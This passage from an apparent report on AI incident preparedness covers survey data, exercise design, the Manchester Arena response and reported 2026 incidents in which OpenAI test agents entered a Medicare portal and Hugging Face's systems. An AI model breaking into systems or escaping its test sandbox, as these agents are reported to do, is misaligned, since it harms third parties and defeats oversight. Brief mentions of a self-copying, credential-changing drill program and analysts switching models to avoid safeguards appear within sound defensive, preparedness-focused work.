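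An organisation can answer a readiness survey accurately and still have a serious failure. In the invented refund case, the retailer could truthfully have told ISACA that it could halt the agent within an hour, but the agent issued 2,040 wrong refunds in 51 minutes.

### How many have held an AI exercise

ISACA's State of Cybersecurity survey, conducted in May 2026, asked about AI incident exercises. News reports of the results disagree because some use the European figure and others the global one. ISACA's European release, *Cyber Teams Stretched Too Thin as Attacks Intensify and Budgets Shrink*, reports that 71% of European organisations had held no such exercise. Infosecurity Magazine repeated this as a figure for organisations in general. *Adopted, Not Rehearsed* (Hinton, 2026) gives both the European figure and the global one, which is 64%. The New Indian Express reports the results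 for India.

| | All respondents | Europe | India |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of respondents | 1,888 | 494 | 147 |
| Have held no AI incident exercise | 64% | 71% | 49% |
| Hold AI exercises regularly | 8% | 5% | 21% |

The global figure includes the Europeans, so the difference between Europe and everywhere else is larger than it appears. If everyone answered the question, about 62% of respondents outside Europe had held no exercise. India's results look much better, and the difference is probably too large to be due to chance alone. But the Indian sample is small, and its respondents may work for unusually large or security-conscious companies, or may define "exercise" more loosely.

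Globally, another 17% included AI incidents in broader cyber exercises and 16% planned to start holding AI exercises. The answers add up to more than 100%, presumably because those planning to start also said they had held none.

Written plans were scarce too. Hinton reports that 48% of respondents worldwide either had no playbook for AI incidents or didn't know whether they had one. In Europe, 3% had mature, formal instructions for such incidents. European respondents were more likely than respondents as a whole to have helped write a policy on AI (60% against 56%), but less likely to have rehearsed an incident.

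The survey also counts a broad range of activities as exercises. A company could leave the 64% by spending an hour discussing Sam, the misleading chatbot, or by shutting down a live agent without warning. The most common topics were leaks of sensitive data through AI systems (24%), phishing and fraud that use AI (23%) and employees misusing generative AI (21%). Phishing with AI is an outside attack, not a failure of the company's own system. ISACA's examples don't include a chatbot that gives wrong answers or an agent that exceeds its instructions, so even some of the 8% may never have rehearsed either failure.

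### What self-reports can show

Respondents give their own views of their organisations. ISACA's releases report "71% of respondents" as "71% of organisations", but several respondents may work for the same company, and one from a large bank counts the same as one from a small consultancy. ISACA also sells AI training and credentials, so it has an interest in showing that companies are unprepared. That doesn't make the figures wrong, and its surveys are still the best available on this question.

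The 64% figure is probably more reliable than the 8% figure, because a security manager gains little by telling a pollster that nobody has rehearsed an AI failure, while one who reports regular exercises may only mean that they are scheduled. However, some respondents may not have heard about exercises in other departments.

Survey results on readiness can depend heavily on how a question is worded. Hinton describes a survey of 3,200 IT and security decision-makers for the data security company Cohesity. Of the respondents, 39% said that their response and recovery plans comprehensively covered attacks on AI systems, but only 3% said that their plans were suited to threats from frontier AI (the most advanced models).

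An organisation can have a written response plan and still not feel ready to use it. TechTarget, in *The incident response mistake 73% of leaders make*, describes a survey of 600 senior security decision-makers about ordinary cyberattacks. 99% of their organisations had a formal response plan, but 73% of the decision-makers said they wouldn't be fully ready to carry it out if a major attack came the next day. That figure may overstate the problem, because "fully ready" is a high standard and Sygnia, the company behind the survey, sells incident response. The decision-makers also felt that executives, lawyers and communications staff slowed things down, but the survey didn't include those colleagues, who might have blamed the security team.

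Questions about AI readiness also need to be specific. Insurers already ask applicants whether they have tested their incident response plans. As Hinton points out, a company can truthfully say yes without having rehearsed a failure involving AI.

An organisation can learn more from self-reports by putting the same questions to several people separately. The retailer could ask the head of customer service, the IT manager, an evening supervisor and the supplier two questions: who is allowed to suspend the refund agent, and how long would it take? If the four give different answers, the retailer has found a problem without holding an exercise.

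### Calls for more practical exercises

Many experts want better preparation for AI incidents, but few have asked for exercises in which people act. Gruetzemacher (2026) argues that there is extensive work on preventing loss of control but very little on what to do once an AI system is outside human control. In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 leaders and experts to rank ways of improving AI security. Incident response frameworks and playbooks came third for cost-effectiveness but weren't among the ten most important priorities.

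Somani and colleagues recommend that AI developers set escalation protocols and hold regular training exercises to make sure the protocols work. Those exercises could still be only discussions. ISACA comes closer to asking for action. It argues for tested procedures to shut down AI systems and says an organisation should know who can halt an AI process, under what conditions and how quickly.

The most practical proposal, and one of the oldest, is to add foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind tools such as chatbots, to Locked Shields, an annual exercise in which national teams defend computer networks against live attacks. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (2023), the proceedings of a workshop, suggests this as a way to explore cyber vulnerabilities. It would not directly test how an organisation copes when its own AI system fails, but the teams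 would have to use real tools to find and contain problems as they happened.

An AI developer could use a similar format to rehearse containment. On a sealed network, its engineers could release a harmless program that copies itself to new machines and changes its credentials whenever somebody revokes them. The staff on duty would try to find and stop every copy, and observers would record when the staff believed they had finished and whether they were right.

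## Real incidents as a check on exercises

Exercises are meant to predict or improve what people do in a real event, and researchers can sometimes use real events to check whether they do. One well-documented case is the Manchester Arena bombing of 22 May 2017, when a suicide bomber killed 22 people as the crowd left a concert. The city's hospitals and emergency services had all practised for such attacks in the previous 13 months, with very different results. In 2026, AI agents broke into other organisations' systems, and the times people took to notice and to tell each other are in public records.

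### Hospital staff after the bombing

Two months before the bombing, Manchester's health services held two one-day exercises a week apart. Exercise Elsa was a tabletop for 108 people, mostly commanders, who talked through a new plan for sharing casualties among hospitals. Exercise Socrates was a real-time simulation that used Emergo, a system of boards and paper casualties. Ambulance staff had to distribute 187 casualties from an imaginary attack on Manchester airport, and the hospitals had to plan their care.

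For *The role of emergency preparedness exercises*, Skryabina and colleagues surveyed health staff who had responded to any of three terrorist attacks in Britain in 2017. Of the 86 people who replied, 79 had responded to the Manchester bombing, and 36 (42%) had taken part in a recent exercise. Three of those 36 had attended an exercise in London. The table shows how many of the other 33 said an exercise had made a difference to their response.

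| Exercises attended | Staff | Said Elsa helped | Said Socrates helped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elsa only | 5 | 2 | |
| Socrates only | 20 | | 19 |
| Both | 8 | 3 | 5 |
| Total | 33 | 5 of 13 (38%) | 24 of 28 (86%) |

The totals strongly favour the simulation, but only eight people attended both exercises and could compare them. Three of them credited Elsa and five credited Socrates, which is hardly a difference. The exercises also suited different people. Elsa was mainly for commanders, whereas 70% of survey respondents did operational work during the attacks, such as treating patients.

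The researchers also interviewed 21 of the Manchester responders, whose examples are more persuasive than the percentages. One had learned from the Socrates exercise to keep operating theatre space free for head injuries, and believed this saved lives. Another said they had fixed some basic problems with the blood supply in the weeks between the exercise and the attack. On the night of the attack, managers decided to use the new casualty plan while it was still in development, and one interviewee said they wouldn't have dared without the results of Socrates. The plan set out how many patients each hospital should expect, which removed a handoff that could have gone wrong, because ambulance control didn't have to phone round and ask.

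The survey found much less when it compared people who had attended an exercise with people who hadn't. The two groups differed clearly on only one of 18 measures, how well people thought their own training had prepared them. They rated their performance about equally, and about 90% of each group said their main role had been clear. Perhaps the exercises changed how people felt more than what they did. But hospital staff work together, and one interviewee's colleagues were glad to have somebody there who knew what to do. If people who had attended helped those who hadn't, comparing the two groups would miss much of the benefit.

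The paper calls its evidence strong and objective, which is too generous. Nobody timed or observed the response for the study. The respondents were volunteers who looked back on the night between August and December, when they knew how it had ended. No junior doctors took part. Three of the researchers had worked for the public health department that delivered the exercises, though not on the teams that ran them.

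The conditions were also unusually favourable, because the exercises were recent and their scenarios closely resembled the attack. One interviewee panicked for a couple of minutes before finding the card that listed their tasks, then "worked like clockwork". They didn't know whether they would have managed as well six months after the training.

### Problems that exercises had already shown

The police, fire and ambulance services did much worse that night. In *Statement from Chief Fire Officer Dave Russel on the Manchester Arena Inquiry*, Russel called his own service's response "wholly inadequate and totally ineffective". The second volume of the Manchester Arena Inquiry's report covers the emergency response. The inquiry's chair, Sir John Saunders, found that Greater Manchester Police had failed to establish proper command from the outset, according to Police Professional's *Inquiry criticises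 failures of emergency services on night of Manchester bombing*. The services' commanders didn't gather in one place, and IFSEC Global reports that they had no effective communication to make up for it.

Much of the work fell to one inspector, the force duty officer. Police Professional's *Police inspector in charge of bombing response ‘overburdened by number of tasks’* reports that 26 minutes after the explosion he was struggling with his several roles and was difficult to reach by phone. The police declared Operation Plato, their response to a roaming terrorist attack, but BTW Media notes that nobody told the ambulance or fire services.

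In May 2016, a year before the bombing, the police took a prominent part in Winchester Accord, a live exercise in which suicide bombers and gunmen attacked a shopping centre. Two months later, Exercise Sherman used the scenario of an attack in the City Room, the arena foyer where the real bomb went off. According to The Independent, Paul Greaney, a lawyer for the inquiry, said the exercises had raised several issues, all of which arose again "in some form or another" on the night of the bombing. Winchester Accord therefore seems to have exposed real problems that the services had a year to fix but did not. Similarly, the New Zealand hospitals had resolved only 28% of their latent safety threats after three months.

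Greaney's wording is broad, however. A large exercise can raise dozens of issues, and some of them would probably recur in any big emergency. A stricter check would count how many of the problems listed in each after-action report recurred on the night, and how many problems arose that no exercise had shown.

The inquiry also heard two explanations for the silence about Operation Plato. The inspector denied being overwhelmed and said he had deliberately kept the declaration from the other services, because he feared they would not send key responders into the City Room if they knew. Saunders concluded that he had too much to do. If Saunders is right, a simulation with constantly ringing phones was the way to find the problem. The inspector's account would instead mean that the services disagreed about how much risk their staff should take, which they could have discovered in a tabletop exercise.

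Another gap was that British Transport Police, who cover the railway station next to the arena, didn't know about Greater Manchester Police's contingency plan for the venue. A tabletop in which officers from the two forces compared plans would have exposed this in minutes.

Fixing the problems their exercises found may explain why the hospitals did well and the police, who had not fixed theirs, did badly. But the two accounts come from very different kinds of investigation. The hospital staff described what had helped them, while a public inquiry examined what the emergency services had done wrong. An equally searching inquiry into the hospitals might have found more failures there.

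### The breach of the Medicare portal

On 18 June 2026 an experimental OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI had set it to research public spending on medicines in an internal test. The agent retrieved internal files and aggregate statistics, but OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patients' records. The government called the impact "relatively minor", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, but was much more concerned about how long OpenAI took to report the breach.

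Most of the dates below come from the Prime Minister of Australia's *Press conference* (2026), OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), and emails tabled in parliament and summarised in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). OpenAI dates its discovery to mid-August, and TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* gives 11 August. The 22 September entry comes from the Guardian's reporting, as summarised in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026).

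| Date | What happened | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 18 June | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| 11 August | OpenAI finds the breach while reviewing past test runs | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a public mailbox at Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal | 84 |
| 11 September | The agency's security staff see the email | 85 |
| 14 September | They begin checking whether the reported weakness is real | 88 |
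| 15 September | They confirm it and tell the national cyber security centre | 89 |
| About 18 September | The agency informs its minister | 92 |
| 19 September | The news reaches the Prime Minister's office, the national cyber security coordinator and the AI Safety Institute | 93 |
| 22 September | Services Australia first contacts OpenAI for details | 96 |
| 24 September | The Prime Minister, Anthony Albanese, tells the public | 98 |

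The email sat unread in the public mailbox for only a day and a half, though the mailbox attracted a lot of criticism. OpenAI accounts for 84 of the 93 days that passed before the Prime Minister's office knew of the breach. For the first 54 days, neither the company nor the government had noticed it. Albanese wanted investigators to find out why the government's own systems had missed the breach, according to Jose and Thomas (2026), in *Albanese calls OpenAI agent’s Medicare breach ‘unacceptable’*.

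The next 30 days are harder to judge. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* quotes OpenAI's explanation that it was "validating and investigating the facts". OpenAI has since said that it wanted to give the agencies a detailed account and should have shared its preliminary findings sooner. It therefore spent some of the month investigating and some hesitating, but the public timeline doesn't show how much time went to each.

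Checking before issuing a warning has some merit. OpenAI's review had flagged activity on three other Australian government websites, but Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, later said those visits appeared entirely normal. An immediate warning might have alarmed three agencies with little reason.

But OpenAI's account was still unreliable after a month. The September email said that OpenAI had found no evidence of the agent accessing credentials, such as passwords. OpenAI's later statement, which IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) quotes, lists credentials among the things the agent retrieved. An agency needs to know quickly if its credentials have been exposed so that it can change them. A short, provisional warning in August would have let Services Australia start its own checks.

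OpenAI also missed a chance to tell Marles in person. He met the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, about a week before the email, and says Altman didn't mention the breach. Altman may have known about it and either forgotten or chosen not to raise it. If he didn't know, the finding had failed to reach him in about three weeks, which would be a failed handoff inside OpenAI.

### Which delays an exercise could have exposed

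A tabletop exercise at OpenAI could have shown that the company lacked a good rule for telling victims. The facilitator needed only to ask: "You know that your agent entered a foreign government's system, but you don't yet know what it took. Do you tell them today?" Anyone who answered yes would then have had to say whom they would contact and at what address. According to Albanese in Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*, Altman accepted that the company's protocols "were not up to scratch". AI companies reportedly discuss such scenarios among themselves, but these discussions help with this problem only if they produce a rule and a list of contacts.

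A tabletop exercise in Canberra could have revealed the problem with the mailbox, because anyone who worked on it could have said that staff routinely checked it once a day. But the organisers might not have invited such a person, and senior officials might well have assumed that somebody reads security warnings as they arrive.

It would probably have taken a simulation to reveal the weekend delay at Services Australia. The staff who saw OpenAI's email on Friday afternoon didn't begin checking its claims until Monday. In a discussion, managers could truthfully have said that the agency's cyber security operations centre works around the clock. A controller could have tested the response in advance by sending a realistic warning to the mailbox one Thursday night and recording when somebody acted on it.

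Such a test would also show whether staff believe the warning. The agency's minister, Katy Gallagher, said the mailbox attracts hoaxes, and an email saying that an AI agent had broken into Medicare could easily look like one.

Services Australia also took 12 days to ask OpenAI for details, although the email had offered a briefing. A tabletop exercise would have hidden this delay if OpenAI's representative had been in the room, but in a simulation somebody would have had to decide that replying was their job.

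Neither kind of exercise would have helped much during the first 54 days. A simulation can measure how staff respond to an alarm, but there was no alarm. A tabletop participant might usefully have asked how anyone would know that an agent had strayed. But the breach came to light because another real incident led OpenAI to search through billions of past runs.

The 30 days of investigation would also be hard to reproduce in an exercise. Most exercises last a few hours, while the reasons to wait can build up over weeks, as lawyers ask for more facts, other work gets in the way and admitting the problem becomes more embarrassing. A tabletop could set a deadline of, say, three days for a first warning, but only a real case would show whether the company meets it despite these pressures.

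### An early sign at OpenAI

In the earlier and more serious incident, in July 2026, OpenAI's agents were being tested on their hacking abilities when they broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Metz and Stone report in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack* that a team at OpenAI had noticed by 26 May that agents under test were reaching the open internet, which they were not supposed to do. Washenko (2026) reports in *OpenAI details the failures that led to Hugging Face breach* that the leaders who dealt with an outage in early July didn't know the significance of what colleagues had seen earlier.

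A simulation could test this kind of handoff by giving one team an odd log entry and, a few weeks later, giving another team an unexplained outage. Observers would then see whether anybody connected the two. The delay matters because people who had seen the log entry that same morning would probably still remember it.

iTnews' *OpenAI models running benchmark breached AI platform Hugging Face* reports that the safeguards on commercial AI models led analysts responding to the breach to switch to a Chinese model. In a tabletop, a participant could say "we'll have an AI model go through the attack logs" and everyone would accept it. A simulation with realistic logs would show within minutes whether the model refuses. Any company that plans to use AI in its incident response can check this in an afternoon, without a full exercise.

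### What a single incident can show

OpenAI wrote that, with the benefit of hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". The observation in May looks like a warning to anyone who knows what happened in July, but the team that made it didn't know, and companies that test AI agents presumably see many odd results that lead to nothing. If, to use invented figures, testers flagged 100 odd results a month and one in 500 preceded a breach, a company that treated them all as emergencies would raise 500 alarms over five months to catch one breach. That might still be worthwhile, but a critic who says OpenAI should have acted on the May observation ought to explain what distinguished it from the results that led to nothing.

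A better response would not have prevented all the harm in either case. The Manchester inquiry didn't attribute all 22 deaths to failures by the responders. In Australia, the agent had already retrieved the files by the time anyone could have sent a warning, though faster notification would still have helped by shortening the time the portal stayed open to others.

Improvements after an incident are just as hard to explain. OpenAI's strategy chief, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary committee that the company now monitors its models in real time during tests and was therefore able to notify the government of New South Wales of another improper access within 48 hours (Infobae, *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA a decir*, 2026). The drop from 84 days to two is impressive, and the monitoring probably helped. But the company had also faced a furious prime minister, which would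 surely have made its staff quicker to report. If OpenAI had held an exercise between the two incidents, someone would no doubt have credited the exercise with the improvement.

Some arithmetic shows how little one case can settle. Consider two theories that seem equally likely at the start. In the first, a good exercise cuts the chance of a badly delayed response from 60% to 30%. In the second, it makes no difference and the chance stays at 60%. An organisation then holds an exercise, suffers a real failure and responds late. The probability that the first theory is right falls from 50% to:

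0.3 / (0.3 + 0.6) ≈ 33%

If the organisation had responded promptly, the probability would have risen to 0.7 / (0.7 + 0.4), or about 64%. Either result should change people's minds a little. To have an 80% chance of telling the two theories apart at the usual 5% significance threshold, researchers would need about 42 incidents at organisations that had held exercises and 42 at similar organisations that hadn't.

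The incidents that become public are also a biased sample. A retailer has little reason to publicise that a supervisor switched off a faulty refund agent in four minutes because she had practised doing it. Inquiries and news reports mostly cover responses that went badly, so they tend to make exercises look less useful than they are.

Compulsory reporting could reduce this bias. In November 2026 the Australian government accepted all 18 recommendations of its review of the Medicare breach. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that the recommendations include mandatory reporting of harm caused by AI within a fixed time, and that companies that report promptly can expect some protection from penalties. If organisations also had to state when they had last rehearsed such a failure, and whether staff had carried out their response in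 the rehearsal or only discussed it, researchers could begin to collect the 84 cases.

In the meantime, an organisation can guard against hindsight bias by writing down its predictions. After an exercise, the retailer could record which steps it expects to fail in a real incident and how many minutes each will take, then compare the list with what happens the next time the refund agent goes wrong. Small failures are enough for this comparison, and there will probably be several a year. If staff repeatedly run into problems that aren't on the list, the retailer should change its exercises.

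## Measuring behaviour in a simulation and what a few runs can show

An organisation can't choose when a real AI failure will happen or which decision the failure will test. If the retailer wants to know whether its evening supervisor would suspend the refund agent in time, it has to stage the failure. A small simulation is enough, but it needs careful planning, and one good result is only weak evidence that the supervisor would act in time in a real failure.

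### Building the simulation

The organisers should start by testing a single decision. FEMA gives the example of city staff sending a public alert about a chemical spill within 15 minutes of first hearing of it. The retailer could test whether the evening supervisor suspends the agent within 15 minutes of the third complaint, without asking a manager. In *The ENISA Cybersecurity Exercise Methodology*, a guide from the EU's cybersecurity agency, Zacharis, Sarri and colleagues (2026) warn that trying to test everything dilutes the results, and recommend testing two or three critical processes. Even two may be too many for a first simulation of an AI failure, because staff who get stuck on the first decision may never reach the second.

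Next, the organisers plant a fault that staff could notice, such as refunds for goods that the warehouse has no record of receiving. They should first test the fault on people who won't take part. Before the experiment with intensive care physicians, Nagendran and colleagues showed the cases to other doctors, who agreed with 93% of the safe and unsafe ratings. The retailer could give the planted refunds to staff at another site, tell them that something is wrong and let them take as long as they like. If those staff can't find the fault, a shift that misses it did so because it lacked the information it needed, not because it hesitated.

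The organisers also need what FEMA calls a ground truth document, which sets out the facts of the scenario that must stay consistent. For the retailer, it would list the false refunds and the minute each clue becomes visible, because hesitation cannot be measured without those times.

The organisers use whichever staff are on the rota, and those staff keep their real access rights. If the simulation runs in a copy of the refund system, the copy must have the same permissions. If everyone in it were an administrator, the simulation wouldn't reveal that a supervisor can't suspend the agent. Ordinary work should continue, and somebody should record how much there was. In the New York hospital drills, Foote and colleagues didn't assess patient numbers or staffing, so they couldn't tell whether a hospital failed because it was badly prepared or just because it was busy.

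The exercise is hard to isolate from customers. The retailer can hold the planted payments and block outgoing emails, but participants may do things that nobody planned for. *Simulation Safety First* (Raemer, Hannenberg and Mullen, 2018) describes a hospital simulation in which a participant, unnoticed, phoned the operator to report a cardiac arrest and made up a room number in another building. The confusion took hours to sort out. The paper recommends running a failure mode and effects analysis on the exercise itself, and counting drugs and supplies before and after. The count matters because simulated intravenous fluid has reached real patients, and one of them may have died as a result. The retailer's equivalent of the count is to delete every planted refund and cancel every temporary login before the next shift starts.

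Everyone involved needs a stop signal. In a handbook template based on HSEEP, people report any danger to a safety controller, who decides with the exercise director whether a real emergency justifies a pause. The signal could be "end exercise", but it shouldn't be "stop", because the organisers hope to hear staff say that about the agent. In a no-notice simulation, staff can't know the signal's purpose beforehand, so a controller has to be close enough to step in.

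The person running the scenario shouldn't also record it. In Foote and colleagues' drills, the actor controlled the exercise while an evaluator came in separately with a hospital employee who knew about the drill. Zacharis and colleagues say that observers must not intervene even when participants make mistakes. Observers also need practice, but of the 20 full-scale disaster exercises that Pek, Quah and colleagues (2023) reviewed in *Use of Simulation in Full-Scale Exercises for Response to Disasters*, only five reported training their evaluators.

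Observers also need a short form. *Documentation framework for healthcare simulation quality improvement activities* (Barlow, Dickie and colleagues, 2017) describes tests of a new Australian hospital before it opened. The team's first form listed every expected step, and observers left most of that section blank. The team cut the number of steps, added "not applicable" to "yes" and "no", and left more room for comments. For the retailer, five or six steps with a time beside each would probably be enough.

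A rehearsal without the participants will show whether the planted refunds appear on time. Zacharis and colleagues also recommend sending every player a test message beforehand. That is sensible for a scheduled exercise but would alert players to an unannounced one, so the retailer should send the test to a dummy account instead.

The debriefing should start with each person writing down when they first suspected the agent, before colleagues' accounts can influence them. The group can then compare these notes with the log. Barlow and colleagues included the people who had played patients in their debriefing, and the retailer could include whoever played the customers. The organisers should allow plenty of time, because trainees in the exercises that Vykopal and colleagues ran consistently wanted more time for discussion afterwards than was scheduled.

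### With or without notice

*GENESISS 2*, a review of research on in situ simulation, reports that both announced and unannounced simulations can find latent safety threats, but that unannounced ones are better for assessing response times and whether anyone takes the lead. So the retailer needs to withhold the date only if it wants to assess either of these.

The main drawback of giving no notice is its effect on staff. *Design of simulation-based medical education* cites a study in which about a third of staff found unannounced simulations stressful and unpleasant, even though they all knew that some would take place within a set period. However, notice may not help much. One comparison in *GENESISS 2* found no significant difference in self-reported stress or learning between teams that had no warning and teams that had an hour's. That result doesn't show whether much longer notice, such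 as a month, would help.

*IN SITU*, a study in an emergency department, reports that staff worried unannounced simulations would take people away from patients. A senior nurse whose lunch break had just been cut to 45 minutes thought it was the wrong time to force anyone into a simulation. This is a problem for organisers, because a failing agent would do most damage on an understaffed evening. But a company that already knows the shift is overstretched doesn't need a simulation to find that out, and should hire more staff first.

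People may also feel tricked. *Simulation-based education*, an article on deceiving learners, points out that clinicians who learn that a patient was an actor may feel betrayed, even if they agreed to such visits months earlier. The best compromise is probably to explain what observers will record and announce a window, such as "once between now and the end of March", since people can't stay on guard for three months. The retailer should let staff opt out and tell the shift as soon as the exercise ends. It should also report results by step rather than by name, because if a supervisor loses a bonus over a simulation, her colleagues will focus on protecting themselves in the next one.

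The most serious danger of no-notice exercises is that somebody mistakes a real alarm for a drill. Raemer and colleagues describe an obstetrician who directed a simulation centre and called a colleague for help with two real emergencies. The colleague came only reluctantly because she thought it was a simulation. Suppose the retailer stages four no-notice failures a year and has one real failure. Four alarms in five are then exercises, and a supervisor who assumes that the latest is another drill will usually be right. If there are instead one exercise and four real failures a year, even small ones, only one alarm in five is an exercise. No-notice exercises should therefore be rare, and staff should have a standing instruction to treat every alarm as real until a controller tells them otherwise.

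### What to measure

Four measures cover most of what the retailer needs to know.

| Measure | What observers record | Common mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Time to recognition | Minutes from the first usable clue until somebody names the agent as the likely cause | Starting the clock when the organisers plant the fault, before anyone can see it |
| Time to first protective action | Minutes from the same clue until somebody does something that limits the harm, such as suspending the agent or holding payments | Counting a meeting or a request for advice |
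| Information lost at each handoff | The share of a fixed list of facts that reaches the next person | Assuming that a message was understood because somebody sent it |
| Wrong stops | The share of sessions without a fault in which staff stop the agent | Never holding a session without a fault |

A simulation needs to record separate times for recognition and action. Zacharis and colleagues define "time to detect" for a phishing exercise as the time between sending the email and the first report of it. A slow result could mean that nobody opened the email, that nobody found it suspicious, or that somebody suspected it but couldn't find the reporting address, and each of these problems has a different remedy.

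They also grade whether the report correctly identifies the sender and the malicious link, and every later handoff can be graded in the same way. Suppose the organisers list eight facts that the supplier needs, including when the fault began, what kind of refund is affected and whether money is still going out. The complaints clerk knows all eight and passes six to the supervisor, who passes five to IT, and the supplier receives three. Which facts were lost matters more than how many. If "money is still going out" disappeared at the first handoff, everyone after that would reasonably have treated the fault as less urgent. Observers should take the facts from messages and call recordings, because asking people during the exercise what they have been told would remind them to find out.

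If the retailer does only a few runs, it should publish every time it measured, not just the average. In the drills at New York health centres, Ali and Williams found that staff took a median of two minutes to screen the patient, but took more than ten minutes in about one drill in six. An agent that issues 40 wrong refunds a minute would issue 80 in two minutes and over 400 in the slow cases.

### Teams that never act

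Some teams won't act before the exercise ends. Leaving them out of the results overstates how quickly people respond and can distort comparisons. In the avian influenza drills by Kyaw and colleagues, staff isolated 57% of patients in emergency departments and 84% in hospital outpatient clinics. Among the patients they isolated, the median time to isolation was 9.5 minutes in emergency departments and 20 minutes in the clinics. Judged on those times alone, the emergency departments look twice as good, even though they isolated a smaller share of patients.

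The organisers should decide in advance on a time limit and what counts as failure. Kyaw and colleagues capped their drills at two hours and counted isolation and masking as a success however long they took. Foote and colleagues ended a drill and recorded a failure if nobody had assessed the patient within 30 minutes. The stricter rule is better for a refund agent, since the losses grow every minute.

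Suppose five shifts face the same fault with a limit of 60 minutes. Three act, after 8, 14 and 25 minutes, and two never do. The average for the three that acted is about 16 minutes, which makes the response look much faster than it was because it leaves out the other two. Entering 60 for those two gives an average of 33, but with a two-hour limit and still no action from them, the average would be 57. The median is 25 minutes under either limit. The clearest summary is that three of five shifts acted within an hour and the median was 25 minutes.

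An interrupted run needs different treatment. If the organisers had called off one of the two unsuccessful runs after 20 minutes because of a real outage, they would know only that the shift hadn't acted by then. Counting the run as a failure would put the success rate at 60%, and leaving it out would put it at 75%. The usual solution, the Kaplan–Meier method, includes the run for as long as it lasted. Four of the five shifts still hadn't acted after 8 minutes, and three of those four still hadn't after 14. Only two were still being observed at 25 minutes, when one of them acted. The estimated chance of never acting is 4/5 × 3/4 × 1/2 = 30%, so the estimated success rate is 70%.

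### Whether observers agree

Two observers watching the same shift may disagree about when the staff recognised the fault. One might choose the moment someone says "that's odd", while the other waits for "it's the agent". The organisers should settle this with written definitions and a practice session, then have two people score at least some runs independently.

The percentage of steps on which they agree can be misleading. Say two observers each judge 50 steps, each marks 45 as completed, and they agree on 42, or 84%. If they had ticked boxes at random in those proportions, they would still have agreed on 82% (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). The kappa coefficient corrects for this:

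kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.84 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.11

That is barely better than chance. The observers agree that most steps went well, but the retailer wants to find the steps that went badly, and the observers agree on only one of those. For times, the simplest check is to list how many minutes apart the two observers were. Nobody needs to rely on an observer for steps that the system log records, which should include suspending an agent.

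### How little a clean run proves

Suppose the evening shift suspends the agent in time. If its true failure rate is *p*, the chance of getting through *n* independent runs without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with *n* clean runs, statisticians usually set that chance at 5% and solve for *p*:

95% upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

| Runs without a failure | Failure rate could still be as high as |
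|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 59 | 5% |

A single success rules out almost no failure rate, because even a shift that fails 19 times out of 20 would occasionally succeed. At one exercise a quarter, 30 runs would take seven and a half years, by which time the retailer would have a different agent and mostly different staff. The retailer would do better to run the same short exercise with many shifts or sites in the same month.

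Even then, the runs may not be independent. Ten runs with the same supervisor mostly show how that supervisor behaves, and staff who have been through the exercise will talk to those who haven't. Either problem would make the true uncertainty larger than the table shows.

A few runs are much better at finding problems than at ruling them out. If the supervisor's login can't suspend the agent, every attempt will fail, so one run is enough to expose the problem. A problem that appears in 30% of runs has a 66% chance of turning up at least once in three runs and an 83% chance in five. Small simulation programmes can therefore be well worth running, even though they can't certify anyone as ready.

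Claims of improvement also need caution. If three of the retailer's five shifts fail before a change and one of five fails after it, the difference could be due to chance. If the same four shifts would have failed without the change, at least three of them would fall before it by chance about 26% of the time.

### Why wrong stops count

A supervisor who suspended the agent at every odd refund would get a perfect score in any exercise that contained a fault, but would also make the agent useless. The organisers therefore need to know how often staff stop a system that is working properly.

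The experiment with intensive care physicians supplies realistic figures. Festor and colleagues found that physicians would stop 83% of unsafe recommendations and 29% of safe ones. Suppose that in practice 1 recommendation in 100 is unsafe. Out of 10,000 recommendations:

- 100 are unsafe, and physicians stop 83 of them.
- 9,900 are safe, and physicians stop 2,871 of them.

Only 83 of the 2,954 stops (2.8%) catch an unsafe recommendation. In the experiment, the figure was about 59%, because a third of the recommendations were unsafe. The physicians' judgement is the same in both calculations, and only the frequency of unsafe recommendations differs. Sampling error makes little difference, since recalculating the 2.8% with the ends of the researchers' 95% confidence intervals gives between 2% and about 4%.

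The 2.8% isn't a forecast, because physicians who rarely saw an error would probably stop fewer recommendations, both safe and unsafe, and a careful doctor could reasonably have declined some of the "safe" doses they rejected. But any exercise with a high rate of planted faults will make stopping a recommendation look wiser than it would be at work.

Whether 35 wrong stops for each correct one is too many depends on how much disruption each stop causes. That ratio may be acceptable if a stop means a two-minute check. But if it means an evening without refunds, staff will soon learn not to stop the agent, and may then hesitate when it does fail. At this error rate, physicians who still caught 83% of unsafe recommendations could stop no more than about 0.8% of safe ones if half of all stops were to be correct.

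To measure wrong stops, the retailer can stage sessions with something unusual but legitimate, such as a product recall that brings in hundreds of valid refunds within an hour. A good supervisor would look into it and leave the agent running. At almost no cost, the retailer can also check its ordinary logs for occasions when somebody suspended the agent and found nothing wrong.

### Combining the two formats

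A tabletop exercise and a simulation work best as parts of the same project. The table lists decisions that the retailer's managers might make in a discussion, each with a way to test it on an ordinary evening.

| What the tabletop settles | What the simulation tests | Result that should reopen the discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Any shift supervisor may suspend the agent | Whether she does so without asking | She phones a manager first, "just to be safe" |
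| An alert goes out after 200 unusual refunds | Whether anyone sees it and believes it | Staff take it for a surge in customer fraud |
| The supplier must hear within 30 minutes | What the supplier actually learns | The message omits that money is still going out |
| A few wrong stops a month are acceptable | How staff react to a product recall | They suspend a working agent in most sessions |

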